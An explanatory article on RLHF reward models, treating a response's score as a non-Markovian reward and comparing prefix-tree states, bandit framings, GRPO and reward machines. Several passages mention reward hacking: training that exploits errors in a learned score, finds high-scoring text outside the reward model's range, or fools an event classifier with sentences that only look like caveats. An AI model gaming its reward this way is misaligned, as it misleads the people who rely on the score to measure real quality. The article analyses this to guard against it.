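# Sequence-level reward models in language-model RLHF as non-Markovian reward learning

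## Reward models, responses and the Markov property

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. People compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). The reward model usually takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, which makes it a sequence-level reward model.

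A single score for a whole text fits awkwardly into reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Much of the theory concerns robots and games, where a reward can follow each step and depend only on the current situation and the move just made. Such a reward is called Markovian. The score of a response seems non-Markovian, because the worth of its last sentence depends on the sentences before it. Researchers in control have developed methods for rewards that depend on history in this way. How much of their work is useful for language models depends on exactly what the score is and how training uses it.

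### From comparisons to a score

A language model generates text one token at a time, where each token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling routine draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because tokens are sampled, running the model several times on one prompt can give different responses for people to compare.

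Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took four continuations of each text from the language model GPT-2 and asked people to pick the best. They asked for choices rather than scores because people had trouble scoring consistently, and comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Around 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of the model's prose, and human judges preferred the result to the original model's output 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy and the reward model learned this shortcut from them.

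Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests, in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine sampled responses at a time, mostly from the imitating model, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This took about 33,000 prompts.
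3. The language model trained against the reward model's score on another 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and to get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

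P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model's parameters should make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so for a pair in which y⁺ beat y⁻ the loss to minimise is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if the score is one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

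These choices are noisy. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the contractors' own rate of agreement, which leaves little room for improvement. The Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as chance, so it can't distinguish two labellers who want different things from one labeller who wavers, and the fitted score ends up somewhere between the two labellers' preferences.

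The reward model is usually a modified language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design, which uses a small linear layer to turn the network's internal state into a single number. In this kind of network, the vector at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the score comes from the vector at the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. If h is that vector, the score is w·h plus a constant, where training sets the weights w along with the rest of the network. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses the same design.

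An AI judge can replace the labellers and save money, but the judge that agrees most often with a fixed set of verdicts need not be the best one to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two short stories with judges that gave a verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the language model reached a higher peak quality when trained against the immediate judges. Quality was rated by a third, larger model, which had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning alone may not explain the result.

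### Training against the score

In the last step the language model trains to raise its score, at a price for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is the language model from which this step starts, usually the product of the imitation step. Write π for the model in training and ρ for the reference model. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ], with y sampled from π.

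The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, which measures how far π is from ρ and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text. Its scores mean little far outside that range, and without the penalty, training will find text there that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep their continuations coherent, since they had asked people to judge only style. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes. On one of their summarising tasks, labellers preferred the model trained this way 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. Unlike new comparisons, the penalty only limits how far training can exploit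 errors in the score, without correcting them.

The best possible π has a simple closed form, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method. Call it q:

q(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into J gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals q, so q maximizes J.

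The ideal trained model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by score. If two responses have equal scores, the odds between them are the same as under the reference model. With β at 0.05, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using, scoring 0.1 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by e², or about 7.4. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

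Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues expressed the score through the trained model's probabilities. Z(x) cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so one can fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

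The closed form does not refer to individual tokens. It treats a response as one choice with one score, so Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, meaning a decision problem with a single move. The model receives a prompt, returns a response and gets one reward, and the episode ends. The software still works token by token. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, programs can apply the penalty at each token, but they add the score only at the last one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual practice.

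### Reward models in current use

Lambert treats the scalar model with its linear layer as the standard design, and it is still used. The main experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) train against an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Several developers of large models have moved to generative judges, which are language models that assess a response by writing text about it. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for its V4 series and uses a judge with a written rubric for tasks that are hard to check, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Nvidia trained a large judge on human preference data for the RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Its earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), cites findings that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. Where a program can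 check the result, as with much mathematics and code, developers often use the check itself as the reward. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining all three kinds of reward. Its developers found generative judges harder to exploit than learned scalar models, but noisier.

Most of these systems still score the finished response. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge marks each rubric criterion 1 or 0 for the response as a whole, and the score is a weighted average of the marks. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference answer and converts its confidence into a single Bradley–Terry win rate. For software tasks in Nemotron 3 Super, an agent may take many actions before its patch passes or fails the tests. The main exception is the process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a response.

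### States, returns and history

The Markov decision process is the standard description of step-by-step decisions. It has states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The Markov property means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a way of choosing actions in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. In RLHF, the language model is the policy, and one response is one episode.

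The return is the sum of all rewards over an episode. Work in control often discounts later rewards by a factor γ below one, but Ziegler and colleagues and *Step 3.5 Flash* set γ to 1, so a reward at the end counts in full. Wang and colleagues write the ordinary RLHF reward as zero at every step except the last, where it equals r(x, y). The return, excluding the penalty, is therefore r(x, y).

A value function gives the expected return from a state when a given policy takes all the remaining actions. For a language model, the state is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, and the value is the expected final score when a given model writes the rest. If three quarters of a model's completions of a half-written answer score 1 and the others score 0, the value of that prefix is 0.75. If a more careful model's completions score 1 nine times in ten, the value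 of the same prefix under that model is 0.9. The value therefore depends on which model completes the prefix, unlike the reward model's score, which depends only on the finished text.

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can be written as R(sₜ, aₜ). A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward also depends on earlier states or actions, so it is written as R(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ). For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for entering an office only if it has already been to the post room. If the state is the robot's position, this reward is non-Markovian, because one robot can earn the point while another entering through the same door does not. The reward becomes Markovian if the state also records whether the robot has been to the post room.

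Whether a reward is Markovian depends on both the reward and the chosen state. A score for a complete response depends on history if the state holds only the latest token, but it is Markovian by definition if the state is the whole prefix.

### The two-letter example

In a small example, there is one prompt, and each response is a string of exactly three letters, each a or b. The letter a stands for a caveat and b for an instruction, as in a reply to someone who asks how to replace a light switch. A good reply opens with a caveat (turn off the power first) and gives an instruction later. A reply with only caveats is no help, and one that opens with an instruction gives any warning too late.

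The score is 1 if the string starts with a and contains a b, and otherwise 0:

| Score | Responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | aab, aba, abb |
| 0 | aaa, baa, bab, bba, bbb |

Each letter stands for a token. The model picks the letters one at a time, from left to right, and receives a score after the third.

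## Taking the whole text so far as the state

The score of a response is non-Markovian if the state is small enough, as the two-letter example proves. Suppose the state is only the previous letter. A Markovian reward can then depend only on that letter and the one the model picks next, so let R(a, b) be the reward for picking b after a. For these rewards to replace the score, the rewards along each string must add up to that string's score.

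The strings aaa and aab share their first two steps and score 0 and 1. The difference must come from the last step, so

R(a, b) − R(a, a) = 1.

The strings baa and bab also share their first two steps, and they differ in exactly the same last step, but both score 0. So

R(a, b) − R(a, a) = 0.

No reward satisfies both equations. A closing instruction completes a reply that opened with a caveat but adds nothing to one that opened with an instruction, and the previous letter doesn't show how the reply opened.

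The argument rules out every way of spreading the score over the three steps, as well as paying it all at the end. A separate set of rewards for each position would not help, because both pairs differ at the third letter. There are 256 ways to give the eight strings scores of 0 or 1, and rewards on pairs of letters can reproduce only 36 of them, even with separate rewards for each position. (For a given middle letter, the effects of the first and third letters must simply add. That holds for 6 of the 16 possible sets of four scores, and 6 × 6 = 36.)

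A state that holds more letters still fails on longer strings. If strings had ten letters and the state held the last five, the model would be in the same state before the final letter of aaaaaaaaab and of baaaaaaaab, and the same contradiction would follow. In general, two histories can share a state only if swapping one ending for another changes the score by the same amount after both.

### The prefix tree

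Here the state is the whole prefix. Picking a letter appends it to the prefix, which gives the next state. The example has one empty prefix, where the model has seen only the prompt, then two prefixes of one letter, four of two letters and eight complete strings. These 15 states form a tree. Exactly one path leads to each state, because the prefix contains every letter picked so far, in order.

On this tree the score becomes a Markovian reward. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary RLHF reward, which assigns the whole score at the last token. The current prefix and that token make up the complete response, so the reward depends only on them. In the example, picking b after aa gives a reward of 1 and picking b after ba gives 0, whereas these were the same step when the state was only the previous letter.

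The construction works for all 256 ways of scoring the strings, and would work for scores drawn at random, so calling a reward Markovian on the prefix tree does not distinguish it from any other reward on those strings. Researchers still usually describe the reward this way. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents this formulation as standard, with prefixes as states, appended tokens as actions, a reward at the end, and randomness only in the model's choice of tokens. *Hista and Numca* (2026) starts from the same formulation to estimate the values of prefixes.

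### State expansion in planning research

Planning researchers were adding history to states long before RLHF. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, studied problems where the goal is to reward behaviour that extends over time. They pointed out that a rich enough state makes such rewards Markovian, but that such a state is hard to design by hand. In their method, the user describes the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the past, and an algorithm builds an equivalent Markov decision process from this description.

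Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, call such a problem a decision process with non-Markovian rewards. Their example has two states and gives a reward only the first time the process reaches the second state. Adding one bit that records whether the process has already reached that state makes the reward Markovian. The expanded process has four states, one of which carries the reward. Every policy for the expanded process corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original with the same expected return, so a solution to one gives a solution to the other.

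These researchers wanted to add as little history as possible, since many planning methods slow down as the number of states grows. The 1996 algorithm is designed to build the smallest equivalent process. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) instead adds variables that track parts of the past, without listing all the resulting states, and relies on the planning algorithm to ignore variables that turn out not to matter. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes the trip too risky to attempt, the planner can ignore when the order came in.

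A prefix keeps all the history, whether or not the reward depends on it, so using it as the state requires no analysis of the reward. This helps with a sequence-level reward model, which is a neural network, because nobody can simply read off which parts of a text its score depends on. The planners, by contrast, began with a formula that specifies which past events count. A much smaller memory would be enough for the two-letter score, and reward machines provide such memories.

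Much of the confusion over whether language models are Markovian comes from not specifying the state. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, call a reward for bringing coffee on request non-Markovian only if the state leaves out earlier requests. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) applies the term to text generation instead, calling it a textbook non-Markov process because each token depends on the full history. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the same process as an exact Markov decision process. The two papers agree on the facts but use different states, a hidden state of limited size in the first and the prefix in the second.

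*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses "Markov state" more strictly, to mean a summary that keeps what future decisions need and drops the rest. A prefix has the Markov property but does not meet this definition.

### What the tree gives up

No two histories share a state on the prefix tree. A delivery robot, by contrast, can reach the same corridor by thousands of routes, and whatever it learns there helps on all of them. The number of states also grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so training almost never visits the same long prefix twice. If a program kept the value of each prefix in a table, each sampled response would improve the estimates only for its own prefixes.

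Treating the whole text so far as the state removes one of the main benefits of having states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm can often manage with data that cover the states well, even if the data cover few of the possible paths. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the two kinds of coverage are the same for language models, which affects how much data training needs. The last prefix and the last token identify the entire response, so data that cover every such pair also cover every response.

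Real systems use a neural network instead of a table. The network turns each prefix into internal vectors and gives similar estimates to prefixes with similar vectors. This generalisation makes training possible, but it comes from the network, not the Markov property, and it can go wrong. Suppose a model picks a and b with equal chance. The prefix aa then has a value of 0.5, because the last letter decides the score, while ba has a value of 0. A network that attends mostly to the latest letters will confuse the two, just as a one-letter state does.

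*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* compares models trained on synthetic logic tasks with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, using either the history of actions or an explicit compact state. The models that use the compact state do better, which is decent evidence that sharing experience between histories matters. But the experimenters could supply a well-defined state for each task, and nobody knows how to write down such a state for a helpful reply to a general request.

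### The argument that a response is a single choice

If each state contains its whole history and the only reward comes at the end, one can leave out the intermediate states and treat the response as one choice. The problem is then the single-move bandit of Ouyang and colleagues, or more exactly a contextual bandit with the prompt as context. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) prefers this description for training with rewards on finished answers. It groups responses into a few reasoning patterns and tracks the probability that the model picks an incorrect one, which is much simpler than tracking every token. *SeeUPO* (2026) also treats a single-turn task as a contextual bandit, but not a multi-turn conversation, where the other party's replies introduce real transitions.

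A stronger conclusion comes from Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*. They examine group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

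Every token in the answer receives this weight. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, and it needs no separate network to estimate values. Samineni and colleagues then simplify the method in four steps.

1. They drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that it has little effect on performance.
2. They assume that the model has changed little since it wrote the answers, so GRPO's limit on the size of each update never applies.
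3. They move the weight outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in an answer.
4. They assume rewards of 1 and 0, so that all correct answers to a question share one positive weight and all incorrect answers share one negative weight.

The result closely resembles filtered supervised training, in which a model generates answers, a checker sorts them, and the model learns to imitate the correct ones. Here the model also learns to avoid the incorrect ones, and the weights differ somewhat. If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of 1.73 and each incorrect answer −0.58, whereas filtered training uses weights of equal size.

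Samineni and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They also tested some of the models trained on GSM8K on MATH-500, which has harder problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for GRPO and then for filtered training on both correct and incorrect answers.

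| Model | GSM8K | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 / 55.7 | 37.7 / 37.9 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78.2 / 76.4 | 71.4 / 65.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.0 / 63.1 | 0 / 0 | 33.0 / 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 / 83.5 | 56.0 / 54.9 | 34.0 / 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 82.4 / 83.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 / 91.5 | – | – |

On GSM8K the methods are always within two points of each other, but the gaps are larger on other benchmarks. GRPO leads by more than five points on Countdown with the larger Qwen-2.5 model, while on MATH-500 it lowers the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score below the 40.8% it had before training. The incorrect answers also matter, since filtered training without them reached only 53.6% on Countdown with the same Qwen model.

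The comparison with PPO tests more directly whether tokens need separate treatment, because PPO estimates the values of prefixes and can weight each token separately. On GSM8K, PPO scored 81.9% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.8% with Qwen3-8B, both slightly below GRPO. So for short problems with checkable answers, treating the response as a single choice seems to lose little.

The implications for RLHF are less clear, because a sequence-level reward model gives graded scores, and a filter that sorts responses into good and bad discards the differences within each group. RLHF also relies on the KL penalty to guard against errors in the score, so one can't drop the penalty as easily as with a reliable checker.

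The derivation also depends much more on the equal weights than on the prefix states. PPO uses the same states and can use the same final reward, yet the derivation does not apply to it. Nor are equal weights peculiar to language models. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same from every step of the episode. REINFORCE, the simplest method for adjusting a policy directly, then gives every step the same weight, even for a robot. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, its update follows

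∇E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ].

With scores of 1 and 0, REINFORCE with equal weights already amounts to training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The resemblance to supervised training is therefore a general feature of simple reinforcement learning, and the title *RL in Name Only?* is too strong. The main weakness of equal weights is noise, because REINFORCE's estimates are right on average but vary a lot from sample to sample, as Yang and colleagues explain.

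Samineni and colleagues also trace the growing length of GRPO's answers to this treatment of tokens. GRPO divides each answer's weight by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 100. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under filtered training on correct and incorrect answers, but not when training used correct answers alone. This is a useful warning about dividing by length, but not an argument against prefix states, because a variant called Dr-GRPO uses the same states without the division.

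### What the token-level view adds

The two descriptions share the same ideal model. To see this, define U(s) for a prefix s as

U(s) = β log E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ], with y a completion of s by the reference model ρ.

This is a kind of value that gives extra weight to the best completions. A theorem of Clavier and colleagues implies that the best model picks the next token k with probability

ρ(k | s) · exp( ( U(s followed by k) − U(s) ) / β ).

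Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), the closed form that comes from treating the response as a single choice. In the two-letter example, with β at 1 and a reference model that picks both letters equally often, both calculations give a 70% chance of opening with a caveat. The token-level view therefore leaves the training goal unchanged but allows other ways of reaching it.

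One of these is to judge a response before it is finished. Under the same reference model, the average score is 0.375 from the empty prefix, 0.75 after a and 0 after b. A search program with these values can abandon b at once and skip four of the eight strings. The bandit description has no such values, because a bandit has no half-finished options. The values have to be learned, however, from a score that arrives only when the response ends. In the simplest training method that Clavier and colleagues consider, each prefix's value is updated from the next prefix's value, so an update carries the final score back by only one token. For a response of 500 tokens, the score takes 500 updates to reach the opening. They solve this with a version that carries the score back over many tokens at once.

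The token-level view also allows rewards partway through a response, such as the KL penalty, which implementations already apply token by token. This lets a token-level method use information about where the model departed from the reference model, which is lost when a bandit method sums the rewards over the whole response.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that the token-level view is better. The proof uses the log-probabilities of a strong model such as GPT-4 as rewards and counts the responses a learner must try to find the best one. With A possible tokens at each of H steps, a learner that sees only the total reward for each response has to try all Aᴴ responses. A learner that sees the reward for each token can notice where a response becomes too improbable and rule out every other response that begins the same way. If some response has a probability of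 at least 1/A, this learner needs at most A² tries. In a tree the size of the two-letter example, that is at most four tries instead of eight.

But the two learners receive different feedback. If the second learner received zero reward at every token except the last, as in ordinary RLHF, it would have no more information than the first and need just as many tries. The proof therefore shows the value of token rewards rather than the value of prefix states.

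Zhong and colleagues used PPO to train a version of Llama-3-8B on the usual final score plus token rewards taken from a model trained with direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses, the model won 27.0% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 19.5% for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the figures were 20.3% and 16.2%. The new method also matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. These gains are substantial, but they came from changing the rewards, since both methods used prefixes as states.

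## Reward machines and what they need in order to work

A reward machine is a small automaton that stores only the part of the history that affects the reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward machines for agents in simulated worlds. Someone has to program the reward for such an agent, but learning algorithms usually treat the program as a black box. An algorithm with access to the information that a task has two stages might learn it faster. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) later simplified the definition and tested the idea more widely. A sequence-level reward model has no such reward program to inspect, which causes most of the difficulty in applying reward machines to RLHF.

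### The definition

A reward machine consists of

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state u₀ and sometimes terminal states that end the episode;
- a finite set of events that the agent can detect, such as picking up coffee;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of events that have just occurred, and gives the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

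In the more general version, δᵣ gives each machine state its own reward function over the environment's states and actions. This lets a designer, for example, penalize a robot at every stage of a task for using large forces.

The machine reads only events, which the labelling function L produces. At each step, L takes the environment's state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns the set of events that occurred.

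In the standard example, a robot on a grid is rewarded for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine stays in state u₀ until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to u₁. Reaching the office while the machine is in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. The labelling function only has to look up what is on the robot's square.

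*LTL and Beyond* proposes reward machines as a common form for reward functions. Users can write a reward in another formal language, such as temporal logic, and software can translate it into a reward machine, so they do not have to draw the automaton themselves.

### A machine for the two-letter example

The two-letter score needs three events: a, b and "last", which occurs together with the third letter. Four machine states are enough. In "start", the model has written nothing. In "caveat", the string opened with a and has no b so far. In "success", a b has followed an opening a, and in "failure", the string opened with b.

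| Machine state | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| start | caveat | failure |
| caveat | caveat | success |
| success | success | success |
| failure | failure | failure |

The machine gives a reward of 1 if "last" occurs and the next state is success, and 0 otherwise. The string aab passes through caveat twice and ends in success, so it receives 1. The string bab goes to failure at the first letter and stays there. The machine can distinguish these two endings, which a state that held only the previous letter could not do.

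The machine could also give the point as soon as it enters success. The totals would be the same for all eight strings, but the machine would give the point for aba at the second letter. Success and failure would then both give no further reward, so one state could replace them and three states would be enough. The timing of the reward therefore affects how much memory the machine needs.

The prefix tree for this example has 15 states. A fair comparison with the machine should also count the position in the string, because the labelling function cannot recognise the last letter without it. With three letters, there are then nine reachable pairs of position and machine state. For strings of n ≥ 2 letters, there are 3n such pairs, while the prefix tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 states.

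| Letters in the string | States in the prefix tree | Pairs of position and machine state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 30 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 60 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 300 |

The machine needs few states because the score is simple. If each string of 20 letters were given a random score of 0 or 1, the machine would almost certainly need more than 32,000 states, because nearly all of the 32,768 prefixes of 15 letters would have different patterns of scores across their completions. The prefix tree is itself a finite automaton, so every score on strings of limited length has some reward machine, and what matters is whether it has a small one.

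### The product construction and replay

To make the reward Markovian, Toro Icarte and colleagues combine the environment with the machine. The new state is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u the machine's. When an action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The probability of reaching s′ is the same as before. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the step taken from it, and every policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original problem. Any standard algorithm can therefore learn on the product. This is the state expansion of the planning researchers again, with the automaton as the added memory.

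The larger benefit comes from knowing the machine's rules. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But the robot's legs and the walls work the same way whether or not it is carrying a cup, so a program can calculate what the same step would have earned with the coffee in hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this for every machine state. From one real step (s, a, s′) they generate, for each state ū in U, the experience

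(s, ū), action a, reward δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), next state (s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))).

All of these experiences go to an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps its current policy did not take. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. The 2018 version of the method kept a separate set of estimates for each machine state, while the later version feeds all the experiences to a single learner.

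Suppose the environment's state in the two-letter example is only the position. A model that writes bab scores 0, but replaying its last step from either caveat or success gives a reward of 1. The learner has thus learned from a failed string that b is the right way to finish a string that opened with aa.

Replay outperformed plain learning on the product in all of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from grid worlds to a simulated running robot. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. With replay, it averaged nine laps by the end of training, while with plain learning it did no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps. With a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for reaching each next machine state, the robot completed about six laps. It ran to each point at full speed and overshot, because the policy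 for reaching that point got no reward for slowing down for the turn.

In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of markers and received a reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method did best. Replay helped little, because replaying a step as if the machine were in a different state seldom produced a reward. Replay also takes extra computing time, because each step requires one update per machine state.

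These gains require a labelling function that somebody can write or learn, and a few machine states that can hold all the relevant history. If the machine is unknown, the learner needs rewards during the episode or many labelled traces (records of events with their outcomes). The environment's states must also recur. Recent work has relaxed some of these conditions, but mostly in small simulated worlds.

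### Detecting the events

On a grid, the labelling function is a lookup. In text, a program can detect some events nearly as easily, such as a closing bracket, a heading or a call to a named tool. But it cannot look up whether a sentence is a caveat, let alone whether it is the caveat the reader needs. Most of the work in the running example is therefore detecting the events that the letters a and b stand for.

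One response is to accept an unreliable detector. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the agent sensors that sometimes report events wrongly. The agent turns each report into a probability that the event occurred, and a logic-based learning program searches for a simple machine that fits the more certain records best. When the agent produces a record that the current machine probably cannot explain, the program learns a new one. During training, the agent keeps probabilities over the machine's states instead of assuming it knows the state. The method performed about as well as hand-written machines at various noise levels, and better than PPO with a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember. But the designers still supplied the list of events, so the agent was unsure only whether a listed event had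 happened. Nobody knows what that list should contain for a helpful reply.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns the labelling function from examples. It trains a classifier on a small set of trajectories, labelled with the events in them, to recognise those events from raw observations. A user can then write any reward machine over the events, and the agent computes its own rewards by running the machine on the classifier's output. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, agents trained this way produced behaviour absent from the labelled data, while methods that learned whole instructions at once failed. The instructions were in a formal language, so the result provides little evidence about understanding ordinary requests.

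This approach is attractive for language models because labelling caveats takes fewer judgements than labelling every combination of caveats and instructions. But the language model may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as it can with a learned score. Writing the automaton by hand does not prevent this if the language model can produce sentences that only look like caveats.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the machine and the labelling function from an expert's behaviour, without a list of events or any observed rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For instance, a writer who wants a high two-letter score will choose b more often after aa than after ba, although the previous letter is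 the same. Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs of histories and use a solver to find a machine and a labelling function consistent with them.

An observer can learn from behaviour only the distinctions that affect future choices. After ab or bb, the last letter makes no difference to the score, so the writer behaves the same way in success and in failure, and the observer cannot tell the two apart. Shehab and colleagues therefore aim for a machine that explains the observed behaviour, which need not be the original.

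They also prove that histories of length |S| · m² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and m is an upper limit on the number of machine states. With two letters as the environment's states and four machine states, that length is 32 letters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the same four machine states, it is 1.6 million tokens, and no computer could enumerate all the histories of that length. The bound covers the worst case, and their active version requests longer histories only where they help. But the method also assumes an expert whose policy is optimal for the hidden reward. RLHF has no such expert to copy, so it starts from people's choices between responses.

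### How much memory a score needs

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, known as regular languages. These patterns can include sequences, loops and conditions, such as "the warning came before the first instruction". A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit, so it can reward a text for containing exactly three examples but cannot check that a text of any length has as many closing brackets as opening ones.

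Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a memory that grows as needed but gives direct access only to its top item. In their example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must leave the way it came. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and removes one for each reversed move on the way out. A stack can also check nested brackets, so it suits code and structured data formats.

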